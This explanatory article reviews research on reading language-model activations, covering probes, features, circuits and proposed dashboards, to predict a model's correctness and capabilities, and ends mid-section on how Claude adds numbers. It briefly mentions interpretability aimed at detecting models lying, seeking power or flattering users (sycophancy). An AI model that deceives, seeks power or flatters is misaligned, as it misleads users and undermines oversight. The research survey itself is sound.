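# Could Interpretability Tools Show in Advance What an AI Model Is Good and Bad At?

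## What would a capability dashboard show?

A capability dashboard is a proposed display that would show users how far to trust an AI model on a given task. It would use tools from interpretability, the field that studies how AI models work by examining their internal activity. The models discussed here are language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody has built a capability dashboard yet, but researchers have built displays of other things and found some of the internal signals it would need.

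Suppose a user asks a chatbot to add nine six-digit numbers. The chatbot gives a total in the same tone it would use for 2 + 2, but a small panel beside the chat reads "long addition: about 70% reliable", so the user checks the total in a spreadsheet.

That panel could be either of two products. One is a warning about a single input, such as that the total for these nine numbers is probably wrong. This would help a person who already has an answer on the screen. The other is a capability profile, which gives a separate reliability figure for each kind of task, such as short sums, long columns and translating Portuguese. This would help an accounting firm decide which jobs to give the model at all. Even an accurate profile showing that the model gets 70% of long columns right wouldn't identify which totals are wrong. A warning can be right about a particular total with no understanding of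 arithmetic behind it, if it is based only on how closely the model's internal activity resembles the activity that came before earlier mistakes.

An average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, serves neither purpose, because it combines results from tasks the model does well and tasks it does badly, while the user needs the model for only one task. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a face classifier that was 90% accurate overall but misclassified darker-skinned women 34.5% of the time.

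The dashboard idea comes from interface design. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) argued that chatbots need instruments for the same reason that cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers. They proposed displaying two things they expected to find inside a chatbot, its internal picture of the user and its internal picture of itself. The picture of itself is closer to a capability profile, though their main example was a light showing whether the system is writing fiction or fact. They called the argument tentative and had run no user studies. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a prototype from their laboratory, a chatbot with a live display of what its internal activity implied about four attributes of the user. Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) cited this prototype in *Dashboards for AI* and argued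 that a useful display does not require a full account of the model's workings, since a few dependable readings may be enough.

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a larger tool as the long-run aim: a "brain scan" for the most advanced models. Most of the problems it should find concern conduct, such as lying, seeking power and weak defences against misuse. But it should also identify the "cognitive strengths and weaknesses of the model as a whole", which amounts to a capability profile. The scan would serve developers more than users, because developers would scan a model, fix the problems they found and scan it again. Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

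Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand fully how models work, but now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The new work focuses on catching and explaining misbehaviour, alongside basic science on how models think and generalise. Only the basic science comes close to mapping what a model is good and bad at.

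### The parts an instrument could read

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes a reply one token at a time by computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picking one and adding it to the text. A long total therefore takes several tokens, and the model has to produce the first digits before the last.

A language model processes incoming text through a stack of layers to produce the next token. Each layer takes in the results of the layer below. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model often used in this research, has 32 layers.

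A model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every layer for every token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that activations carry rich information about a model's computations but that people can't read them directly, so they train copies of the model to turn the numbers into sentences. Anyone who wants to read activations has to run the model on their own machines or work for the company that does. Much of the evidence therefore comes from small open models and carries over only loosely to the leading models of 2026.

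A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property, such as "the answer will be right", from a model's activations. They ask the model many questions, record its activations, and mark each answer right or wrong. Then they fit a weight for each activation, plus a constant, so that the total is high before right answers and low before wrong ones. Suppose a toy model has three activations, 0.8, 0 and 0.35, and the probe has weights 2, −1 and 1 and a constant of −0.5. The total is 1.6 + 0 + 0.35 − 0.5 = 1.45. A standard function, 1/(1 + e^−x), converts any total to a number between 0 and 1, in this case 0.81. A real probe does the same with thousands of activations.

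Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay guide from 2026, points out that a probe is only as good as the contexts its makers thought to include, and that a working probe reveals very little about how the model does anything. A probe fitted on trivia questions may have learned only what trivia mistakes look like. On kinds of input absent from its training data, it would still output percentages, but they could be worthless.

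A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to a concept people can name. A direction is a particular mixture of the activation numbers. For example, if the mixture 0.8, 0 and 0.35 appears whenever the text concerns cats, new activations in roughly the same proportions suggest that the text is about cats. Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, using sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many features, few of them active at once. He thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. How real these features are is disputed. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the same model produced different maps. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, that researchers can now understand most single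 neurons in very large models directly and never needed to untangle them first.

A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that together carry out a task. Amodei gives the example of a model answering the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A feature for Dallas triggers a feature for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" triggers Austin. If researchers understood the circuit for addition equally well, they might be able to see in advance which sums it would get wrong, and at which step. So far they have traced a small number of circuits, largely by hand, and Amodei expects there are millions.

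Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, have already shown readings of this kind to ordinary users, in a chat window with a live chart of six traits of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To find the direction for sycophancy, for instance, they instructed the model to flatter in some runs and to be honest in others, then subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other. The interface takes the activations at the last token of the user's message, before the reply begins, and computes how far they lie along that direction (a·v/‖v‖², where a is the activations and v the direction). In a randomised study with 246 people, users who saw a chart got better at anticipating and judging the chatbot's behaviour, by about a third of a standard deviation, and became less overconfident in their predictions.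 A chart that updated throughout the conversation did better than a fixed one by a similar margin.

The six traits are empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sycophancy, sophistication and roboticness. None is a skill, and the method would not easily carry over to skills. Researchers can get a model to flatter or do the opposite by asking, but if they ask it for wrong sums, they get deliberate errors, which may look nothing like the errors it makes while trying to be right. The readings closely matched the intended strength of each trait (R² of at least 0.90, where 1 is a perfect fit), but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the intended strength was what the researchers had asked for in the model's instructions. They did not measure how strongly each trait appeared in the replies.

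### How to grade the panel

Suppose a probe scores five answers by how likely each is to be right. The three right answers get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the two wrong ones get 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6. That is five of the six pairs, or about 0.83.

That number is the AUROC, the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. Researchers like it because plain accuracy is easy to misread. *LLM Microscope* (2025) reports that activations at the first token of the output predict correctness with about 75% accuracy. If the model answered 75% of the questions correctly, a predictor that marked every answer as right would also be 75% accurate, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

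A good AUROC isn't enough for a useful warning, because somebody still has to choose the score below which a dashboard flags an answer. With a cut-off of 0.5, the panel in the example flags the answers scored 0.4 and 0.2. The answer scored 0.4 was right, so the user checks it unnecessarily, while the wrong answer scored 0.6 goes unflagged. A cut-off of 0.65 catches both mistakes with the same single false alarm, but in real data, catching more mistakes usually means more false alarms.

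The panel's percentages also have to be calibrated, meaning that answers rated 80% likely to be right are right 80% of the time. AUROC does not measure this. The five scores above have an average of 0.56, and three of the five answers (60%) were right, which is a fair match for so small a sample. Halving every score would leave their order and the AUROC of 0.83 unchanged, but the average prediction would fall to 0.28, far below the model's actual success rate. Conversely, a panel that gives every answer the model's overall success rate is perfectly calibrated on average but cannot show which answers are more likely to be right.

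Real methods can also do well on ranking and badly on calibration, or the reverse. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a comparison of confidence measures, reports the two separately for Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. On one benchmark, SelfCheckGPT, a method that compares several answers to the same question, had an AUROC (the ranking measure) of 0.80 but a calibration error of 29 percentage points. BSDetector had a calibration error of only 16 points but an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than a coin toss. A warning light needs good ranking, while a profile that prints percentages needs good calibration, so a study that reports only AUROC shows at most that the warning light could work.

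### In advance of what?

"In advance" has three meanings in this research: before the model finishes an answer, before it starts one, and before anyone has tested it on that kind of task. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) covers the first two by sorting error predictors according to how much of the answer they use. Some predictors compare several complete answers, and some examine just one. Both kinds come too late to give advance notice, though they may still keep the user from acting on a mistake. Others use only the opening tokens, or only the question.

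A prediction made partway through an answer is most useful when answers are long. Many models now write a chain of thought, reasoning text that precedes the final answer and can take minutes to generate. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that reads activations over the question and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, roughly three dozen words. The test excluded responses that had already stated an answer by then, since the probe could have relied on it. On the remaining 412, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. Only 45 of the 412 were wrong, so the figure rests on few mistakes, and looped models, which pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly, may differ from ordinary models. Zhu and colleagues found that the opening part of an answer is often enough for a useful estimate in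 the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Llama 3 families. Their method stops reading when a fixed number of new tokens leave its list of the most informative tokens unchanged.

Predicting confidence before the model starts answering is far faster than waiting for the full response. On Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that an early reading takes 25 to 44 milliseconds after the question, compared with tens to hundreds of seconds for one that needs the whole response. With the early reading, a system could decline the question, look something up or set aside more computing before answering. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the model's ability to handle a question at all, which this kind of reading estimates, from the reliability of a finished answer. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*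 (2025) describes an earlier probe that was also read right after the question. It beat chance on trivia but did worse on mathematics.

Such early readings can only be so accurate. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Zhu and colleagues define the best possible score as the expected error given what the predictor has seen, u*(I) = E[U | I], where U is the error and I is the available information. A predictor that has seen only the question can at best report how often the model fails on it. A warning this early is therefore already a small part of a profile, because it estimates the model's reliability on one question.

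Early readings can also come from outside the model. Zhu and colleagues also built a predictor called MetaUE, which passes the question through a separate text-reading network and never uses the activations of the model that will answer. MetaUE is an outside predictor, meaning it sees only the question or the model's past results, and it came close to more compute-intensive methods in several settings. Any probe that reads activations before the model answers has to beat outside predictors to justify using the model's internals.

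The most demanding meaning is prediction before anyone has tested the model on the kind of task in question, which would let a developer fill in a profile without running every test. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt at this. A model stores far more concepts than it has numbers to store them in, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Lu and colleagues expect interference and mistakes when a task needs two concepts at once and their directions lie close together. Their measure for a pair is half the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is zero when they are at right angles and grows as they get closer to parallel.

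They tested the interference measure on two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They computed interference from the model's activations on each step alone ("author of *1984*", "birth year of George Orwell"), then checked whether the model could answer the combined question. On Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy fell steadily as interference rose, with a correlation of −0.855 when questions were grouped by interference. Results were similar on OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The measure also predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in other languages, except for Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B, perhaps because that model learned many facts in Chinese directly.

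This result is impressive, with two reservations. Lu and colleagues kept only questions whose separate steps the model already got right, so only the combination of steps was untested. Correlations across groups of questions also look stronger than predictions about single questions, so the result better supports a profile of the model's abilities than a warning about a single question.

A later attempt that used skills instead of facts failed. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested whether features of single skills, extracted with probes, could predict which pairs of skills would interfere in Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B. None of the eight tests on held-out pairs gave a significant result, and the rank correlation over 24 pairs was −0.16, well within the range expected by chance. The probes may be at fault, a possibility the paper mentions, and 24 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate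 relationship. But an accountant's request usually combines skills, such as reading a table and then adding a column, and it is still unproven that interpretability tools can predict, before testing, how well real language models will handle such combinations.

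## Can a model's activations predict whether its answer will be right?

Researchers have had more success predicting whether a model will get a single question right than predicting how well it will combine two skills, which is harder. *No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether activations recorded before a model writes anything can predict if its answer will be correct. It used six open models: Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, Qwen 2.5 7B from Alibaba, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B from the French company Mistral, and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen that the Chinese company DeepSeek retrained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Parameters are the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and the "B" in a model's name stands for billions of them. All six came out in 2024 or early 2025, so they are far weaker than the leading models of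 2026.

### A direction made from two averages

The researchers gave a model a question and recorded its activations at the question's last token, after it had processed the whole question but before it had written anything. They then let it answer and compared its answer with the known correct answer. The model always picked its most probable next token, so each question had one fixed outcome, right or wrong.

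After thousands of questions, they averaged the activations in two groups: μ_true for the questions the model answered correctly and μ_false for the rest. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, w = μ_true − μ_false. To score a new question with activations h, they measured how far h lies along that direction from μ, the midpoint between the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

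The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose a toy model has only two activations, which average (4, 1) before right answers and (1, 5) before wrong ones. Then w is (3, −4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 3). If a new question produces activations of (3.5, 2), they differ from the midpoint by (1, −1), so the score is (1×3 + −1×−4)/5 = 1.4. The score is positive, so the activations are on the side of the right answers.

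This is a difference-of-means probe, which is calculated from two averages, without the search for good weights that an ordinary probe needs. Its score can rank questions but is not a probability, so it can't be reported as "70% reliable". Cencerrado and colleagues chose it to test whether a single direction in the activations is enough to separate questions the model will answer correctly from those it will get wrong, and they accept that a more flexible classifier might predict better. The probe worked well with as few as 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 gave results as good as the full set of 48,540.

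To choose which layer to read, the researchers set aside 10,000 trivia questions, tried every second layer in the small models and every fourth in the large ones, and kept the layer that ranked answers best. Early layers did poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle layers. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

### Good on facts and sums, poor on word problems

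The researchers found the probe's direction using TriviaQA, a large set of general trivia questions, then applied it unchanged to five other kinds of question. Three ask for facts: the country a city is in, the birth year of a notable person, and the country that won a given Olympic gold medal. The fourth has short sums such as 5 plus 2, and its prompts also show subtractions and three-digit multiplications. The fifth is GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school word problems, such as how many clips Natalia sold in two months if she sold half as many in the second month as in the first.

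The researchers compared the probe with two other methods. The first was an outside predictor, a classifier that learned from the trivia results which questions the tested model tends to get wrong. Its input was the text of the question, which a separate OpenAI model turned into 3,072 numbers. The second was the model's stated confidence, which the researchers asked it to give as a percentage. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

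| Questions | Probe on activations | Classifier on question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Short sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

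On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. A stronger version that used decision trees scored 0.83 to 0.90 and beat the probe for all six. So on questions like those in its training data, a predictor that doesn't use the activations does at least as well as the probe.

The probe's advantage appears on unfamiliar inputs. It outperformed both alternatives for every model on cities and birth years, and on medals only the text classifier on Qwen 2.5 7B did better. The text classifier probably learned which subjects and phrasings go with hard trivia. That would help little with the city questions, which differ only in the name of the city.

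Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the signal does not carry over to arithmetic, but their table shows this only for word problems. On short sums, the trivia probe scored 0.78 to 0.86, as well as it did on trivia. It failed on word problems, where the two rival methods also scored no higher than 0.60.

The success on arithmetic calls for some caution, because the text of a problem shows how hard it is. Almost any model can add 5 and 2, and many will fail to multiply 531 by 955 without writing out the steps. A rule that counts digits and looks for the word "times" might rank the problems just as well, but the researchers did not test one. The text classifier failed on these problems, but this is weak evidence against such a rule because the classifier was trained only on trivia. Other researchers have trained probes directly on arithmetic, which is a fairer test of what activations reveal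 about it.

The failure on word problems may be partly due to the prompt, whose examples give only a final number with no working. The models got only 11% to 44% of the problems right. Choosing a different layer would not have fixed the probe, since even the best layer for GSM8K, picked with hindsight, gave only 0.55 to 0.68. A probe trained on the word problems did somewhat better, classifying 65% to 67% of them correctly, against 50% for the trivia probe. So the activations contain some information about success on word problems, but it lies along a different direction from the one for trivia.

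In one case, asking the model how confident it was worked better than the probe. On short sums, the stated confidence of Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.913, while the trivia probe scored 0.835. The probe would have scored 0.979 if the researchers had read layer 32 instead of layer 76, but they could learn that only by testing on the sums. Stated confidence scored near 0.50 on sums for three of the other five models, so a dashboard could not rely on it for every model. The 70B result still suggests that stated confidence may be a serious rival to probes in larger models.

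A probe can also have a good AUROC on unfamiliar inputs and still classify them poorly with a fixed cut-off. On city questions, the trivia probe for Ministral 8B had an AUROC of 0.84, but its accuracy with a fixed cut-off was 50%, no better than chance. The scores probably all shifted in the same direction on the new kind of question, which preserved their order but put nearly all of them on one side of the cut-off. With a direction and cut-off learned from city questions, accuracy was 77%. A developer would therefore need graded examples of each kind of task before using a probe to warn of wrong answers, and collecting those examples already means testing the model on that task.

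Some of the probe's success also doesn't help users. A few of the models sometimes replied "I don't know", which the researchers counted as wrong. The probe gave these replies even lower scores than ordinary mistakes. Predicting them raises the AUROC, but users don't need a warning when the model has already said it doesn't know.

### Code that a model has yet to write

Programming offers a cleaner test because a computer can run the code and check it. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 444 tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The model's first attempt passed the tests on 40.1% of them. Di Cicco fitted an ordinary probe to the activations at the last token of each task and used it to predict these outcomes, with an AUROC of 0.881 averaged over 50 random splits into training and test sets.

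Such a probe might only be measuring the length of the task description. Length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657, and more flexible classifiers based on length did no better. To remove the effect of length, Di Cicco estimated how each activation rises or falls with it, subtracted that part, and trained the probe again on what was left. The retrained probe still had an AUROC of 0.842.

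The study did not control for difficulty, a much more obvious alternative explanation for the probe's score. LiveCodeBench sorts its tasks into easy, medium and hard, and the study mixed all three. As an invented example with the same overall pass rate of 40%, suppose the model passed 80 of 100 easy tasks, 35 of 100 medium ones and 5 of 100 hard ones. A predictor that knew only the tier would then have an AUROC of 0.85, counting ties as half. That matches the probe's score after the length correction, without any access to the model. Di Cicco gives no pass rates by tier, so the real figure could be higher or lower. Scoring the probe separately within each tier, or comparing it with a text classifier like the one in *No Answer Needed*, would show how much it adds.

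The probe may also have been partly predicting the length of the answer. Each attempt had to fit in 1,024 tokens, so a task that needed a longer program would fail however well the model understood it. The reported margin of ±0.008 covers only the variation from reshuffling the same 444 tasks, and it would probably be wider for new problems. The result may not hold for larger models, since Di Cicco tested only this one.

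*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) tested probes on six diffusion models for code, which produce a program by cleaning up a noisy draft over several passes. The probes detected information about correctness in all six, but did not consistently beat the models' own confidence.

### Earlier attempts

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had tried the same idea in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They trained the company's own models, with up to 52 billion parameters, to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. For training data, the model answered each trivia question 30 times. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the model saw the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They retrained the whole model along with a small added part that produced the estimate, which takes more training than a probe.

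Their results have the same pattern as those in *No Answer Needed*. After training on trivia alone, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia, 0.928 on arithmetic and only 0.624 on GSM8K word problems, even though the prompts for those problems included worked reasoning. It scored 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on LAMBADA, a story-completion benchmark. Adding arithmetic, Python and story completion to the training data raised the score on word problems to 0.752, even though the data still included no word problems. That is encouraging for a dashboard, since it suggests a predictor trained on more varied tasks works better on a new one.

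Calibration transferred less well than ranking did. The estimates were very close to the actual success rates on trivia, but on new tasks they were often far off and mostly too low. The trivia-trained model gave uniformly low estimates on story completion. The broader training corrected this but led to overconfidence on word problems, where the trivia-trained model had been underconfident.

The estimates responded sensibly to new information. The largest model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which US state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the estimate rose to 78%. They had never trained the model on questions with source material, so the estimate depended on more than a fixed list of hard topics.

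Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, predicted accuracy on whole subjects rather than single questions. They gave models only a subject's name, in a phrase such as "This document describes Napoleon", and trained a probe called KEEN to predict what share of questions about that subject the model would answer correctly. The data covered 3,472 subjects with about five questions each. Across six models, KEEN's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and all six are now several generations old. A probe trained on question-answering also predicted how accurate the model's biographies would be, with a correlation of about 0.6.

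KEEN is closer to a capability profile than anything in *No Answer Needed*, because one reading covers every question about a subject. A more readable version of KEEN, which translates activations into words from the model's vocabulary, suggested where two of the models were strong. Their answers were better when the activations pointed towards words such as "Senator", "Players" or "Movie", so these models apparently knew more about politicians, athletes and films. However, the probe cannot identify which claims about a subject will be wrong. It might estimate that 55% of what a model writes about Napoleon will be true, but it cannot show that the name of his military academy is among the errors.

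Several groups have since trained probes to predict errors from the question alone. In *FactCheckmate*, Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) predicted whether models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B would give wrong answers to encyclopedic, science and medical questions, with 66% to 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the finished answer as well usually raised accuracy, by between a few and about 15 percentage points.

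Results were less encouraging on multiple-choice questions. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) used probes to read Llama 3.1 8B's activations before it wrote an explanation and picked an option. The probes could often predict which option the model would choose, whether it would decline to answer, and whether it would break a formatting rule, but their accuracy was close to chance when predicting whether the chosen option would be wrong. Ashok and May suspect that a probe cannot detect an error if the model lacks the knowledge to recognise it. Lucky guesses may also contribute, since a model can pick the right option without knowing the answer. Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions for that reason.

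### Self-knowledge, difficulty or fame

Suppose a probe gives a low score to a question about an obscure medieval bishop. The probe may be detecting a signal that this particular model never learned the answer, which researchers call self-knowledge. It may instead be detecting that the question is hard for any model, or that the name is rare. All three would produce a good AUROC. But a predictor without access to the activations can judge difficulty from the text and check on Wikipedia how well known the bishop is, so only self-knowledge would justify reading the activations.

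Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate self-knowledge from question difficulty using two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but were trained on different texts. They compared the models' estimates of whether they knew the answer on trivia questions that only one of them got right, 650 for A and 826 for B. Model A's estimates averaged 46% on the questions it got right and 41% on those B got right. Model B's averaged 48% on its own and 41% on A's. If the estimates measured only general difficulty, the two models should have agreed on which group was easier. Each model instead gave higher estimates on the questions it got right, so some of the signal is self-knowledge, but the gap is only about six percentage points.

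Alnuhait and colleagues argued that difficulty was not a factor in their results. They trained the same classifier on the activations of Llama 2 7B's word-embedding layer, which represents each word separately before the model combines them, and its accuracy on medical questions fell to 52%. This control is too weak to support their conclusion, because averaging separate words loses most of what makes a question hard. *No Answer Needed* shows how much a good text classifier can infer from the question alone.

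A much stricter test compares a model's own activations with those of another language model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict when one model would be right, using either its own activations or those of another model that had processed the same question. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics. The other model's activations usually worked just as well, and Gemma's were often the best outside source for predicting the other models' mistakes.

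This does not rule out self-knowledge, because the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe on Gemma's activations could therefore predict Llama's success just by predicting Gemma's. When the researchers looked only at questions where one model succeeded and the other failed, a model's own activations had a consistent advantage of about 5% on facts and none in mathematics. The advantage on facts grew from the early and middle layers upwards, which fits the idea that a model retrieves stored facts as the question passes through its layers and that the activations reflect whether it found something. Results for a larger model, Qwen3 32B, followed the same trends.

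That advantage is much smaller than the trivia probe's lead on city questions in *No Answer Needed*, where it beat the text classifier by 7 to 22 hundredths of AUROC. Ashuach and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of question, while the city result came from applying a trivia probe to a new kind. Activations may help mainly because probes trained on them transfer better to new kinds of questions. But *No Answer Needed* compared its probe only with a text classifier and the model's stated confidence, not with a probe on a second model's activations. If such a probe also transferred well from trivia to cities, the lead would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

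A probe that reads only the question cannot distinguish successful attempts at that question from failed ones. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, activations from early in the reasoning added little to a predictor that already included each question's difficulty, but they could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty alone cannot do.

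Fame is harder to rule out as an explanation. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, the trivia probe gave its highest scores to Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and its lowest to Jim Carter, a British actor, and David Keith, an American film-maker. Language models tend to answer more accurately about famous people because those people appear more often in the training text. A probe could therefore predict correct answers by detecting a familiar name rather than whether the model has learned the birth year. Mistral 7B was ten years off on the birth year of A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, and the probe gave that question one of its highest scores among the wrong answers.

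Gottesman and Geva compared how well KEEN and fame predict a model's accuracy, measuring fame by views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Page views correlated with accuracy at 0.25 to 0.32, about half of KEEN's figure. Raw page views are a crude measure, since a few celebrities have enormous numbers. On a logarithmic scale, page views predicted the accuracy of Vicuna 13B's biographies almost as well as KEEN, with a correlation of 0.65 compared with 0.66, but KEEN was still the better predictor in every other test.

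The better evidence for KEEN comes from changing what a model knows while the fame of the subjects stays the same. The researchers trained LLaMA 2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 subjects. Its accuracy on questions about them rose by 0.16 on average, and KEEN's score rose by 0.18, though the probe had not changed. Wikipedia traffic could not explain the higher score, so the probe must detect something about what the model has stored.

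In the same experiment, the extra training also damaged the model's answers about other subjects, and KEEN's scores often did not reflect the damage. For 85 of those subjects, average accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while the score rose from 0.46 to 0.49. The information was still in the middle layers, where KEEN takes its reading, but the later layers no longer turned it into correct answers. When the researchers bypassed those layers, accuracy returned almost to its old level. KEEN therefore measures what a model has stored, which may differ from what it can use. A company that put such a probe in a dashboard would have to check it again after each model update, because the dashboard could keep showing the old figures.

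How much a probe adds also varies between models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared each probe with the best of four predictors that use only the question, including its words, length, subject and expected difficulty. On a new set of 784 factual questions, the probe on Qwen3-1.7B's activations was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of the four, which is within the noise. On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, the gain was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

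Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model but gained only 5.8 points, so size does not explain the gap. Kazei points to Meta's training of Llama 3, which included teaching the model to decline questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly. About 83% of Llama's gain remained when Kazei left out the questions the model declined, so the probe was not just predicting refusals. If training is the cause, developers could make their models easier to probe by teaching them to recognize what they don't know. A probe's success on one model would also be a poor guide to its success on another.

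There are some signs that these probes work better on larger models. The probe in *No Answer Needed* carried over most consistently in the 70B model, and Ashok and May's probes improved with size across Llama 3 models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. But both studies used only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so it is hard to say how well such probes would work on the leading models of 2026.

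Even when a probe detects something specific to the model, it may be detecting whether the model judges its answer to be right instead of whether the answer is right. The two usually agree, so *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) collected cases where they conflict. Four models of up to 14 billion parameters answered questions about mathematics and film actors, eight times each. For each question with both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each and separately prompted the model to judge whether it was correct. The useful cases were right answers that the model judged wrong and wrong answers that it judged right, such as 197 for 14 × 14.

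Lu then built a direction by subtracting average activations for wrong answers from those for right ones, the same method as in *No Answer Needed*. On the conflicting cases, this direction tended to score wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected. This happened in all eight tests where Lu applied a direction from one subject to the other. The direction tracked the model's confidence, even though the labels used to build it marked only whether each answer was correct.

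This result has two limits. Lu read the activations at the last token of the answer, so a probe that reads only the question might behave differently. Lu also took the conflicting cases from questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and kept only strong judgements, so the result does not show how common such conflicts are in ordinary use.

Lu's finding fits the rest of the evidence, though. *No Answer Needed* found that "I don't know" replies had the lowest scores, and it suggests that its direction could measure confidence. A measure of confidence would still be useful, since models are wrong more often when they are unsure. It would be least useful when a model is sure of a wrong answer, which users are more likely to act on without checking.

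## How do language models do arithmetic, and can their activations mark a wrong sum?

A probe would have to detect something about the right answer itself to catch a model's confident mistakes. Arithmetic is a good place to look for that signal because researchers can generate as many problems as they like and check the answers automatically. Several groups have also traced how models add in enough detail to identify the components responsible. If interpretability tools can show in advance where a model will make mistakes, arithmetic should be one of the easier cases.

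Most of this research is on mental arithmetic, where the model has to answer right after the equals sign without writing any steps.

### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. Single neurons, the small units inside each layer, tend to do several unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a substitute network that imitates Haiku's computation with 30 million features. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features strengthen or weaken which others. They checked parts of these graphs by altering features in Haiku itself.

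To learn what a feature does when a model adds, researchers ran 10,000 prompts, one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted the feature's activity at the equals sign on a square grid. A feature that responds to sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds whenever the first number ends in 6 appears as evenly spaced stripes.

For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One path approximates the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other path handles only the last digits. It leads from a number ending in 9 to a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", and from there to "the sum ends in 5". The two results combine near the end of the network to favour 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

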